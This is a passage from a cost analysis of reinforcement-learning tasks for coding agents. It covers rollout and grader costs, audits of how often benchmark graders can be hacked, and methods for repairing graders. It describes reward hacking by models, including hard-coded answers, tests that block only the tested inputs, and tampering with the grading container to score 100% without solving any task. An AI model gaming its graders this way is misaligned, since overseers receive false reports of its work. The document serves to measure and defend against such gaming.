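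Research can add far more rollouts than production training does. Yan and colleagues report that Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes, which are isolated copies of a task's software, for 122 training runs in two weeks. The runs used SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 coding tasks. Each rollout normally takes one sandbox for the model's work and another for grading, which suggests around 3,100 rollouts per task, although some sandboxes probably went to attempts that failed for technical reasons. The model had only 35 billion parameters, so each rollout was cheap. A developer should therefore calculate the cost of research and production runs separately, using the cost per rollout of the model trained in each.

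The right group size depends on how hard the task is. If the grader gives only a pass or a fail and each rollout passes with probability q, the chance that all G rollouts in a group get the same score, and so are wasted, is q^G + (1 − q)^G. Mehta and colleagues calculate that with a 5% pass rate and groups of eight, this happens 66% of the time. Groups of 64 would reduce it to about 4% but would take eight times as much compute.

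Mehta and colleagues made small groups of rollouts more useful by giving partial credit. Their reward was the share of required checks that a rollout passed, so a rollout that passed three of 12 scored 0.25. On tasks that changed existing software, a rollout scored zero if it broke something that had worked before. With partial credit, rollouts could differ in score even if none fully solved the task.

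### What the tokens in a rollout cost

The formula uses a single price per token, as if the model had written the whole rollout, but much of the text comes from tools, such as file contents and command output. The model also reprocesses the earlier text each time it chooses an action. Software caches the results, which greatly reduces the compute needed for rereading but doesn't eliminate it.

Suppose a rollout has 60 turns that add 1,000 tokens each, and the model writes a third of those tokens. The final transcript has 60,000 tokens, but by then the model has reread a total of 1.77 million. Take illustrative prices of $15 per million tokens written, $3 per million tokens of new input and $0.30 per million tokens reread from the cache. The model's own text costs 30 cents, the tool results cost 12 cents and the rereading costs 53 cents.

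At $15 per million tokens, the simple formula gives 90 cents, which is close to the total of 95 cents only because overcharging for the tool results roughly offsets leaving out the rereading. The formula is too low for longer rollouts, because rereading roughly quadruples when the number of turns doubles. With 120 turns, the formula gives $1.80 and the full cost is $2.98.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured token use for eight models on SWE-bench Verified. Input accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. The token counts run into the millions because they count text again each time a model rereads it, so multiplying them by $15 per million would greatly overstate the cost. It is unclear whether the "millions" in jsd's comment also include rereading.

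Removing tokens from tool output doesn't always save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of them raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

A task's token use is hard to predict without running the task. Bai and colleagues found only a modest correlation (0.32) between tokens used and experts' ratings of difficulty. Models' predictions of their own token use were too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use. A few trial rollouts will give a developer a better estimate. On average, the most expensive of four rollouts of the same task by the same model cost about twice as much as the cheapest, though token use could differ by as much as 30-fold.

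Models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The increase was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognize when a task is unsolvable and stop. If so, a task that is impossible because of a faulty prompt or grader may use more tokens per rollout than a sound one.

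A developer with its own hardware can calculate its cost per token by dividing the hourly cost of a GPU by the number of tokens it generates in an hour. For example, if a GPU costs $2.40 per hour and generates 1,000 tokens per second, a million tokens cost 67 cents, or $1.33 if the GPU is idle half the time. Idle time can be substantial because some systems wait for every rollout in a batch to finish before they update the model. *WAR* (2026) cites a finding that the longest response in a batch can be tens of times as long as the median.

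### Low, middle and high cases

Published training runs from 2026 mostly have shorter rollouts than Mechanize forecast. According to *WAR*, coding rollouts often reach tens of thousands of tokens. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a limit of 65,536 tokens and 60 turns in training, and twice as many tokens in evaluation. The training limit was lower to contain the cost of making several rollouts per task. Mehta and colleagues allowed 262,144 tokens.

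The most demanding tasks probably need much more. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord estimates that a rollout at the limit of a leading model's abilities would take more than a million output tokens. *QwenGyre* (2026) describes an agent that built a Python library with nine packages and delegated parts of it to other agents. Together they made 636 requests to the model. If each request reread 50,000 tokens, the rereading alone would cost about $9.50 at the cached price above.

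The following cases combine these figures.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per rollout | 50,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $1 | $5 | $15 |
| Rollouts per group | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Uses | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Cost per rollout | $0.05 | $1 | $15 |
| Cost per use | $0.40 | $16 | $960 |
| Lifetime compute | $0.40 | $48 | $4,800 |

The token prices are the weakest part of the table because developers don't publish what a token costs them. The low price roughly matches the hardware example, the high price is the one Mechanize used, and the middle price assumes a threefold markup. The middle case also assumes three uses, a compromise between Erdil's two statements.

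The high case uses 12,000 times as much compute as the low case. The four inputs tend to rise together, so combining their extremes exaggerates the range less than it would if they were independent. Hard tasks have long rollouts and need large groups, and developers are most likely to use them on their largest models. A single task in the high case uses as much compute as 100 in the middle case, so it would be a mistake to apply the middle figure to every task in a collection.

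In the middle case, compute adds 2% to 24% to the cost of a task bought for $200 to $2,000. Mechanize's argument is weak for such a task but strong for a generated one. A developer that spends ten cents generating a task and $48 training on it could double its spending on generation and raise the total by only 0.2%.

### The running cost of graders

Every rollout also needs a grade, so the developer has to add the cost per grade × group size × number of times the task is used. When the grader is a test suite, most of this cost comes from running the sandboxes.

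Yan and colleagues give each sandbox two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory, and normally grade each rollout in a fresh sandbox. In a sample of their runs, the sandboxes in which the model worked were idle 74 to 91% of the time, waiting for its next action, but their processors and memory stayed reserved. At the 20 cents per machine-hour assumed in the previous section, 15 minutes for the rollout and five for the tests cost about 7 cents. That is more than the cost of the tokens in the low case, but small compared with it in the other two cases.

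A model that judges open-ended work can cost far more. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 12 billion parameters to correct or retract false claims in its own answers. Checking a correction properly required a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search. They estimated that grading 300 training steps this way would cost $344,064, assuming 32,768 attempts per step and one search per attempt, at $35 per thousand searches. The estimate excludes Gemini's tokens and the extra attempts needed to replace groups with identical scores. However, a more accurate grader might have trained the model equally well with fewer attempts.

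Their own method graded attempts with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict Gemini's verdicts from a model's internal activity. Grading took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, it cost about $3,818, or about 0.04 cents per attempt, compared with 3.5 cents for the search.

This 90-fold saving probably overstates the difference between the two methods' full costs, because the $3,818 excludes the cost of the Gemini verdicts used to train the probes. Prasad and colleagues also work at Goodfire, which develops methods of this kind. A developer can't simply switch to a cheaper judge. When Prasad and colleagues had the 12-billion-parameter model grade the attempts in an earlier version of the project, the model they trained made more false claims than before.

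At a fixed price per grade, a judge raises the total cost by a larger percentage when rollouts are short. A price of 3.5 cents per grade would add 28 cents to the low case, an increase of 70%. It would add $1.68 to the middle case and $11.20 to the high case, less than 4% in each. But a judge that must read the whole rollout costs more as rollouts get longer. At $3 per million input tokens, grading a million-token rollout costs $3, which would add $960 to the $4,800 in the high case.

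## Measuring how many tasks are flawed, and what the measurement costs

A developer can estimate how many of its tasks are hackable by having a model attack a sample of them. For coding tasks, the model calls cost well under a dollar per task. It is harder and usually more expensive to decide whether an attempt that passed the grader was actually wrong.

### The procedure

Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how this works.

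1. Draw a sample and check that each reference solution passes its own grader. Rajan took 50 tasks and dropped one whose reference failed. For the same reason, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports results on only 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones Epoch could validate on its own infrastructure.
2. Have a named model attack each grader. Rajan gave the attacker the bug report, the tests that a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, labeled as the fix it must not submit. The attacker proposed up to three patches (changes to the code) per task, and he ran those it was fairly confident in.
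3. Compare the text of each passing patch with the reference, ignoring spacing and comments. If the two match, the attacker has simply fixed the bug.
4. Run the remaining patches and the reference on the same inputs. A second model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks those that the bug report describes. The script runs twice on the reference, to discard inputs whose results vary by chance, and once on each patch.
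5. Count a task as hackable if at least one passing patch behaves differently from the reference. Report the rate together with the attacker's name and what it could see.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed, on 14 of the 49 tasks. On three of those tasks, every passing patch was identical to the reference fix or differed only trivially. Comparing the patches with the reference fixes led Rajan to exclude these three tasks, which lowered the rate from 28.6% to 22.4%, or 11 tasks.

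Even the lower figure may include some valid fixes, because two correct programs can behave differently on inputs the bug report never mentions. Rajan also read the patches himself and judged that eight of the tasks (16.3%) had real hacks. The rate is 8.2% if a task counts only when the difference appears on an input the bug report describes. The rate for the same 127 patches therefore ranges from 8% to 29%, depending on the counting rule.

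### How the rate changes with the attacker

Rajan repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt from the reference and three times without it. The table gives the average of the three runs for each condition.

| Attacker | Saw part of the reference? | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input in the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
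| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 32.0% | 10.2% |

An auditor normally has the reference solution, but a model in training doesn't. The 57.8% figure is therefore a better guide to what an audit can find, and the 32.0% figure is a better guide to what a model of similar strength might find for itself early in training. Part of the gap arises because the excerpt shows the attacker which answer to avoid. With the excerpt, 6 of 141 passing patches matched the reference, compared with 28 of 91 without it, so the check against the reference matters most when the attacker hasn't seen the reference.

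A single attack also misses some hackable tasks. The three runs with the excerpt found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks, but 35 were hackable in at least one run. Sonnet 5.5 therefore detected at most 81% of hackable tasks per run on average, and Sonnet 4 detected at most 31%. Both rates could be lower, since there may be hackable tasks that no attack found.

The largest audit covers command-line tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. The attackers couldn't see the graders. A judging model classified 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as hacks, and these hacks affected 409 tasks (22% of the total). In Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, 47 of 89 tasks were hackable.

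Those figures are uncertain, because an overlapping group of researchers had already published lower counts from what appears to be the same audit, with the same total of 3,632 hacks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968 (16%), and only 13 of 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the accompanying dataset, which has 331. Both full audits attribute 238 of the hackable tasks to Shen and colleagues' SETA collection, so the whole increase comes from the Terminal-Bench family, in which several benchmarks share tasks. Much of the increase is probably due to how the researchers matched duplicates. A safer estimate is that 16 to 22% of the tasks were hackable.

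Zeng and colleagues also tested how much an attacker's knowledge matters. They gave three models three attempts at each of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks and counted the tasks that each model hacked at least once.

| Attacker | Saw only the task | Also saw known exploit patterns | Also saw the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 46.1% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
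| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers chose tasks that a weaker model could already solve, so these rates don't describe the whole benchmark. But the measured rate ranged from 37% to 100% on the same tasks.

The rate per task is also higher than the rate per attempt. When GPT-5.6 Sol saw only the task, it hacked 68.6% of the tasks, but 43.5% of its attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, three attempts per task would have hacked 82% of them. The shortfall suggests that some tasks are hard to hack even with repeated attempts, so a fourth attempt on the same task is likely to find less than the first did.

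An audit must also state whether tampering with the grading process counts. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, because the tests ran in a container that the model could modify. If such tampering counts, every task in those benchmarks was hackable. It makes more sense to report such a fault once, for the shared grading system, than to count it hundreds of times.

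### Newer graders, and faults that attacks miss

Rajan later used Sonnet 5.5 to attack four benchmarks released in 2026, once showing it only what a model normally sees of the task and once showing it the tests as well. He counted a submission as a hack only if it failed an additional test or a corrected grader that the reference solution passed.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks attacked | Hackable |
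|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Coding | 100 | 23% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Coding | 112 | 8.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Command line | 62 | 3.2% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific computing | 67 | 1.5% |

The low rates at the bottom are encouraging, but each attack was a single short attempt. On SWE-bench Pro V2, another 35 tasks had passing patches that his checks could neither confirm nor clear, so that attacker's rate could be between 23% and 58%.

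Rajan also gave an attacker up to an hour on each science task, and it hacked none of the 61 tasks it finished. He then tested the graders for 40 tasks without an attacker, by corrupting the correct outputs in known ways, such as rescaling numbers or shuffling rows, and submitting them. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, and his one-shot attacks had hacked none of those five tasks. One of these graders checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table.

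Zhang and colleagues do something similar for code by removing a line from the reference solution and checking whether the tests then fail. These checks are cheap and repeatable. They reveal graders that are too lenient, while attacks reveal shortcuts that a model might take, so a developer has reason to use both.

A high pass rate in existing results mostly shows that a task is easy to pass, so it can't replace an attack and a comparison with the reference. Rajan tested whether models pass hackable tasks unusually often, using 134 public sets of results on SWE-bench Verified. Tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack had pass rates 28.6 percentage points higher than other tasks of the same rated difficulty. But the gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for all tasks on which the attacker had produced any passing patch, including a correct one.

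### Tasks that can be gamed and attempts that were

A hackable task does no harm in a rollout where the model solves it without exploiting the flaw. To measure how often graders had rewarded wrong work in practice, Rajan examined training data from SWE-smith, the collection of artificially inserted bugs. The data include 5,016 rollouts that researchers had used to train a coding model, each selected because its patch had passed the tests.

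He recovered 3,973 patches, of which 280 matched the reference. From the rest, he tested one patch per task, 873 in total, across 12 code repositories. Of those, 61% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% (169 patches) did so on an input that the bug report described. A model then judged those 169 cases against the bug report and considered 60 wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The harmless cases included differences in formatting or in the order of results. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did.

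The 60 wrong fixes are 6.9% of the 873 patches. A second model, which didn't see the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of them and called another 32 wrong. The rate is 6.4% if we count only the patches both models called wrong, and 10.5% if we count those that either did. The 873 exclude patches that matched the reference, so the rate among all rewarded patches is about half a percentage point lower. A second pass over the remaining rollouts, using slightly different checks, brought the total to 324 of 5,016, or 6.5%.

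The same kind of check found 5.4% of 485 patches to be wrong in R2E-Gym, another public training set, and 2.3% of 384 rollouts in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. The Open-SWE-Traces figure rises to 4.4% if it includes eight cases that only one of two screening models flagged as wrong. In two of the nine confirmed cases there, the tests covered only unrelated changes that the original programmers had made at the same time, so a patch that ignored the reported bug earned full marks.

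These rates are much lower than 22% or 58%, but the two kinds of rate measure different things. Suppose 20% of tasks are hackable, and a model solves every task honestly in 45% of rollouts and games the hackable ones in another 5%. In 10,000 rollouts spread evenly over the tasks, it earns 4,500 honest passes and 100 gamed ones, so 2.2% of its passes are wrong. If training then raises gaming on the hackable tasks to 50% of rollouts and lowers honest solutions there to 25%, 1,000 of 5,100 passes are wrong, or 19.6%, even though the share of hackable tasks is still 20%.

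A cost model needs both the hackable share, which determines how many tasks might need repair and how far gaming could spread, and the wrongly rewarded share, which describes what one model learned from at one point in its training. The SWE-smith figure is also a poor forecast for reinforcement learning, because its rollouts came from a model that had never trained on those rewards. A model trained with the same graders for thousands of steps has more chances to find their faults.

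The two measurements can find different faults, as they did on DeepSWE 1.1. Rajan's attacker hacked nine of its tasks. He then checked 1,344 passing submissions from ordinary attempts by five leading models, on 103 tasks that he hadn't already fixed or excluded, and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. Those 12 came from eight tasks whose faults the attacker had missed. Together, the two checks found at least 17 faulty graders among about 112 tasks, or 15%.

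The standard of proof can matter more than the choice of measurement. Rajan notes that TestJack, an audit that writes new tests and keeps those that the reference passes, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE. The two audits examined different attempts, but a gap of nearly 50-fold suggests that they define wrong work very differently. Rajan's rule required a difference on a stated requirement and the agreement of three model reviews, so it will miss some real faults. A rule that treats any failed new test as proof will penalize valid solutions that differ from the reference.

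### Graders that reject correct work

Attacking a grader can't reveal that it is too strict, so auditors usually start with tasks that models fail and check whether the grader rejected valid solutions.

The first version of SWE-bench took its tasks straight from public code. Zhang and colleagues report that 93 developers screened 1,699 of these tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. Three experts reviewed each task, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed the screening.

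Many faults survived in SWE-bench Verified too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every issue they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of all 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name the prompt never mentioned, and in 18.8% the tests checked for features the prompt didn't request. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

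The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. The true share would be higher if some of the other 362 tasks were also faulty, which is quite possible because a model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible, and in one case the model's reasoning referred to release notes for the relevant change.

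OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, applies a similar process to the original SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks. AI agents with access to each task's software investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of all tasks). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). The share of flagged tasks that were not broken was 30% by the first review and 13% by the engineers' review, compared with 22.5% in Dan and colleagues' review of 200 flagged tasks. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the audit doesn't show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

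*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* quotes a comment describing an independent audit of all the tasks, which found that 15 to 24% were unsolvable. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's estimate that about 30% are "broken", since that category also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

OpenAI's audit, like Dan and colleagues' review, mostly found faults that make correct solutions fail. The engineers judged that the main problem was tests that cover too little in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

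There is less evidence outside coding. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a check of 150 failing verdicts from five benchmarks in which models operate websites and desktop software, which found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. This share of failing verdicts can't be converted into a share of flawed tasks without knowing how the failures were distributed across tasks.

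### What an audit costs

Rajan reports his spending on model calls, which gives the following costs per item.

| Audit | Items checked | Bill | Cost per item | Faults found | Cost per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, attacks and comparisons | 49 tasks | $14.36 | 29 cents | 35 tasks | 41 cents |
| SWE-smith training data | 873 patches | $45.88 | 5.3 cents | 60 patches | 76 cents |
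| R2E-Gym training data | 485 patches | $26.75 | 5.5 cents | 26 patches | $1.03 |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 rollouts | $2.51 | 0.7 cents | 9 rollouts | 28 cents |

The first bill covers several attacks on every task. Sonnet 4's attack alone cost $1.43 for all 50 sampled tasks, or about 3 cents each. The last audit was probably cheap because a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote the comparison scripts. Longer attacks cost more. Zeng and colleagues spent an average of $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task to attack and repair graders repeatedly.

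These bills leave out three other costs, the smallest of which is running the containers. Rajan mentions "a few Docker-hours", which would cost a dollar or two at the 20 cents per machine-hour assumed earlier.

Engineering costs far more. If an engineer spends two weeks building the audit software at $100 an hour, the work costs $8,000, or about $9 for each of the 873 SWE-smith patches. Over 50,000 items, it would cost 16 cents each. Mistakes in the software also take time to find. Rajan's first version lost any files that a patch created, and he had to rerun five patches after fixing it.

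The third omission is human review. If a person had spent 15 minutes on each of the 169 SWE-smith cases with a relevant difference, the work would have taken 42 hours and cost about $4,200, or $4.84 per patch tested. With engineering and review included, the audit would have cost about $14 per patch instead of 5 cents.

Having several people review every suspicious task costs even more. OpenAI doesn't state the cost of its SWE-bench Pro audit, but five engineers reviewing 286 tasks makes 1,430 reviews. If we guess that each review took half an hour, at $100 an hour the total is $71,500, or $98 per task in the benchmark and $287 per broken task found. A developer could save money by asking for five opinions only when the first two disagree.

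### How many tasks to sample

If a fraction p of all tasks is hackable and the developer tests n tasks at random, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If 20% of tasks are flawed, the standard error for a random sample of 100 tasks is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. About 95% of such samples would give a rate between 12% and 28%. Halving the standard error to 2 points takes a sample of 400 tasks.

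At Rajan's rate, going from 100 tasks to 400 raises model fees from about $29 to $117. Human reading costs much more. Sonnet 5.5 produced about 47 passing patches in each run on 49 tasks, so one run on 100 tasks would give about 96. Reading them at 15 minutes each costs about $2,400, or about $9,600 for 400 tasks. Whether the larger sample is worth the money depends on the decision it informs. If the developer would audit the whole collection at any flaw rate above 10%, a result of 20% from 100 tasks is already fairly convincing.

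Small samples are especially unreliable for detecting rare faults. If 2% of tasks are hackable, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none. The hour-long attacks on science graders found no hacks in 61 tasks, but the same attacker could still be able to hack almost 5% of such tasks.

Rajan's headline result had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points across three runs with Sonnet 5.5, but that measures how much the attacker's success varied on the same 49 tasks. By the same formula, the standard error from the choice of tasks would be about 7 points for a random sample of 49. Rajan instead took the first 50 tasks in the dataset's order, which came from only two of its 12 repositories, so the true rate for the whole benchmark could lie outside even that wider margin.

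Tasks that share an environment raise a similar problem, because they often share faults. Suppose the 100 sampled tasks include ten from each of ten environments, and the correlation between faults in the same environment is 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the standard error rises from 4 points to 7.7. The sample is only as informative as 27 independent tasks. Testing a few tasks from many environments is therefore better than testing many tasks from a few.

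A larger sample doesn't correct for an attacker that misses faults or a judge that raises false alarms. If the audit detects a share d of hackable tasks and wrongly flags a share f of sound ones, then

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

If an audit flags 20% of tasks, catches 80% of the flawed ones and raises no false alarms, the true rate of flawed tasks is 25%. If it still flags 20% of tasks overall but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, the two errors cancel out and the true rate is 20%. A developer can estimate the false alarm rate by having people reread some of the flagged tasks. Zeng and colleagues checked 49 tasks by hand and found no false alarms. The detection rate is harder to estimate. The developer can plant known faults in sound graders and count how many the audit finds, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

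### Applying public rates to a private collection

Almost all of these rates come from public benchmarks and datasets, so they are only a proxy for the rates in the private tasks that developers train on. Publication can also distort the results. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. An attacker may therefore submit a correct fix from memory, whereas on an unfamiliar task it would have had to look for a shortcut. Rajan acknowledges that this could explain some of the passing patches that matched the reference.

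How a collection was built probably matters more. SWE-bench tasks use tests that programmers wrote to check one particular change, whereas a vendor can design a grader for the task from the start. The much lower rates on recent terminal and science benchmarks suggest that careful grader design can help, although the attacks on them were brief. Automatically generated tasks may be flawed more often. In the command-line audit, 238 of the 409 hackable tasks came from SETA.

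A developer that hasn't yet audited its own tasks could assume that 20% of its coding tasks are hackable, and check whether its plans would change at 5% or 50%. It could reasonably assume that 2 to 7% of rewarded rollouts are wrong before the model has learned to game the graders. It should soon replace both assumptions with its own measurements, since attacking 100 of its tasks takes about $30 in model fees and a few days of someone's time.

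## Pricing a repair and checking that it worked

Engineers have repaired coding tasks for roughly $50 to $200 of labor per task, and models have done it for 24 cents to about $4 in fees. The engineers mostly fixed graders that reject correct work, while the models fixed graders that accept wrong work. A bad repair of either kind can leave a task as easy to game as before or make it impossible, so the price has to include the cost of checking that the repair worked.

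### Repair by engineers

The revision of SWE-bench Pro gives the best public figures on human labor. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of its 731 tasks and discarded 89, and they report 404 hours of work by contracted engineers. That averages 33 minutes per task across the whole set, or 50 minutes for each task repaired or discarded. They don't say what the engineers earned, so the table assumes three rates of pay.

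| Hourly pay | Total | Per task in the set | Per task repaired or discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $20,200 | $28 | $42 |
| $100 | $40,400 | $55 | $84 |
| $200 | $80,800 | $111 | $168 |

With the 25% overhead and 30% margin assumed earlier, a vendor would charge about $150 for work that costs $84 in pay. The engineers also relied on runs in which four model setups attempted every task. If each run cost $2.90, the average for Claude Code in the later tests, the runs added about $12 per task.

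These averages probably understate the cost of a difficult repair. Dan and colleagues describe the 404 hours as the time the engineers took to judge the 200 tasks that their audits had flagged, which would be two hours per task. Only 68 of the 200 stayed in the benchmark with an edit. Dividing all the review time among those 68 gives almost six hours per repaired task, or $594 at $100 an hour. By contrast, 223 of the 391 repairs changed only grading files, for instance to run just the relevant tests instead of a project's whole test suite. Such an edit may take minutes, especially if it works for every task from the same repository.

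When fixing a prompt, the engineers had to state any behavior that the reference solution adds and the tests check, but not how the reference implements it. They didn't loosen a test to match a prompt, since that would change what the task measures. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference, then wrote a solution from the edited prompt, and the engineers kept the edit only if that solution passed. This check is convincing but slow. If each blind solution took two hours, checking the 69 prompt edits that followed from flags would take 138 hours, a third of the reported total. Dan and colleagues later dropped 16 of those 69 tasks anyway, so nearly a quarter of these edits were wasted.

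The repairs helped models solve tasks honestly. Of the 27 tasks with repaired prompts, 18 had not been solved by any model setup before the repair. Afterwards, all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18.

They did much less about gaming. Rajan's one-shot attacks hacked 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the revised benchmark. The accepted solutions included a table of the 16 queries that the tests used and a security option that blocked only the two inputs in the tests. Allowing for sampling error, this implies that about 95 to 200 of the 642 remaining tasks are hackable by that attacker. Nobody ran the same attack on the old version, so the rate may have fallen. But the engineers wrote almost no new tests. Of the 34 tasks their audits found to have weak tests, they discarded 33 and added a single assertion to the other, which did nothing about weak tests the audits had missed.

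*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair of 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. Rajan had found four wrong submissions that graders in the old version accepted, and the repairs fixed none of those graders.

Buchanan and colleagues had AI agents collect bug reports and transcripts and propose edits, which a maintainer had to approve. The reported precision and recall imply that the agents flagged about 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that maintainers eventually repaired. Some proposed edits treated only the symptom, for example by loosening a text pattern until a rejected answer passed, without settling what the task required. A developer planning to use agents this way should therefore budget for someone to read the proposals.

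Five of the 28 tasks account for about 63% of the total change in pass rates across the repaired tasks. Pass rates on these five rose from at most 15% to over 50%. A developer with little money for repairs could therefore start with tasks that strong models almost always fail.

Some repairs also don't last. Twelve of the 28 tasks broke after release because the software packages, websites or other services they depended on had changed. Developers can detect this by rerunning the reference solution. If the run takes five minutes at 20 cents per machine-hour, it costs less than 2 cents, so a developer can afford to repeat it before every training run.

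### Two checks for a repaired grader

The grader for the Roman-numeral task introduced at the beginning tests only IV, IX and XL, so it accepts a program that merely stores three answers. To repair the grader, the developer adds a test, then runs that test on the reference solution, which must still pass, and on the program with the stored answers, which must now fail.

A test that XII gives 12 meets both conditions because it rejects the wrong program and accepts the reference. A mistaken test that XII gives 13 would reject both programs, and testing IV a second time would reject neither.

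These checks require only two runs of the test and no judgment. They are necessary because models often write bad tests. In Rajan's first repair experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests meant to block known exploits of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed on the reference solution, 65 failed (61.9%). Rajan also examined six failing tests from a separate run and found a specific bug in each. One asserted that a function decodes special characters, when the function is meant to encode them. Another would pass only if the software allowed an operation it is designed to reject.

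Models also tend to approve such tests. Rajan had a judging model decide whether each test would block its exploit, then ran the tests to check. The runs settled 61 of the judge's 92 approvals, and only 31 of those were right. In 14 cases the test failed on the reference, and in 16 it passed on both the reference and the exploit, so it blocked nothing. Discarding tests that fail on the reference removed the 14 errors, but 16 of 42 approvals were still wrong, because running a test on the reference can't show whether it blocks the exploit.

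Results were worse for whole tasks, because a task counts as repaired only if the tests block every known exploit. In a run that didn't check the tests against the reference, the judge rated 7 of the 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. That run cost $5.57 in model fees for one confirmed repair, while the judge's count implied a price of 80 cents per repair. A run that first checked the tests against the reference cost $3.60 and produced two confirmed repairs, or $1.80 each. These prices are rough because there were so few tasks.

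A bug in Rajan's own software also affected the second run. Another experiment had overwritten the file of exploits, so 19 of the 20 exploits the model wrote tests against were not the ones Rajan had confirmed. A separate script applied the parts of a code change that fit, ignored the rest and ran the tests anyway. Neither mistake produced an error message. A developer that automates repairs needs its software to stop when a step fails.

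Rajan's later pipeline did much better. It ran each test on both the reference and the wrong solution, and kept the test only if the reference passed and the wrong solution failed. It produced such tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith training data (90%), all nine in Open-SWE-Traces, and all 23 hacked tasks in the SWE-bench Pro revision. Part of the improvement comes from an easier goal, since each test had to stop one recorded wrong fix instead of every known exploit of a task. But the pipeline also no longer relied on a judge to decide whether a test worked. For the other 34 wrong fixes in SWE-smith, it reported that it had no repair instead of falsely claiming success.

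### Correct solutions that fail both the old expectations and the new test

A test can meet both conditions and still damage the task. Suppose the new test requires lowercase "xii" to give 12, although the prompt doesn't mention lowercase. The test looks sound because the reference happens to handle lowercase and the stored-answers program doesn't, but a program that correctly converts every numeral in capitals now fails.

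Rajan's repair of eight DeepSWE tasks shows how hard it is to rule out that new tests reject correct submissions. He ran the new tests on 437 submissions that the old graders had accepted, and the tests rejected 31. Reviews had already confirmed that 12 were wrong, but nobody had reviewed the other 19. The new tests reject at least 4% of correct submissions if all 19 are correct, but if all 19 are wrong, the tests caught more wrong submissions than the repair was designed to catch.

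The developer needs to test a repaired grader on several correct solutions, preferably ones that differ from the reference. The developer can rerun honest solutions saved from earlier rollouts, or have a model or a person solve the task again, and should judge the repair by the honest solve rate.

### Attacking and repairing in rounds

Zeng and colleagues built these checks into an automatic loop. A fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made the repairs, and stronger models then attacked the results. On Terminal-Bench, the loop worked as follows.

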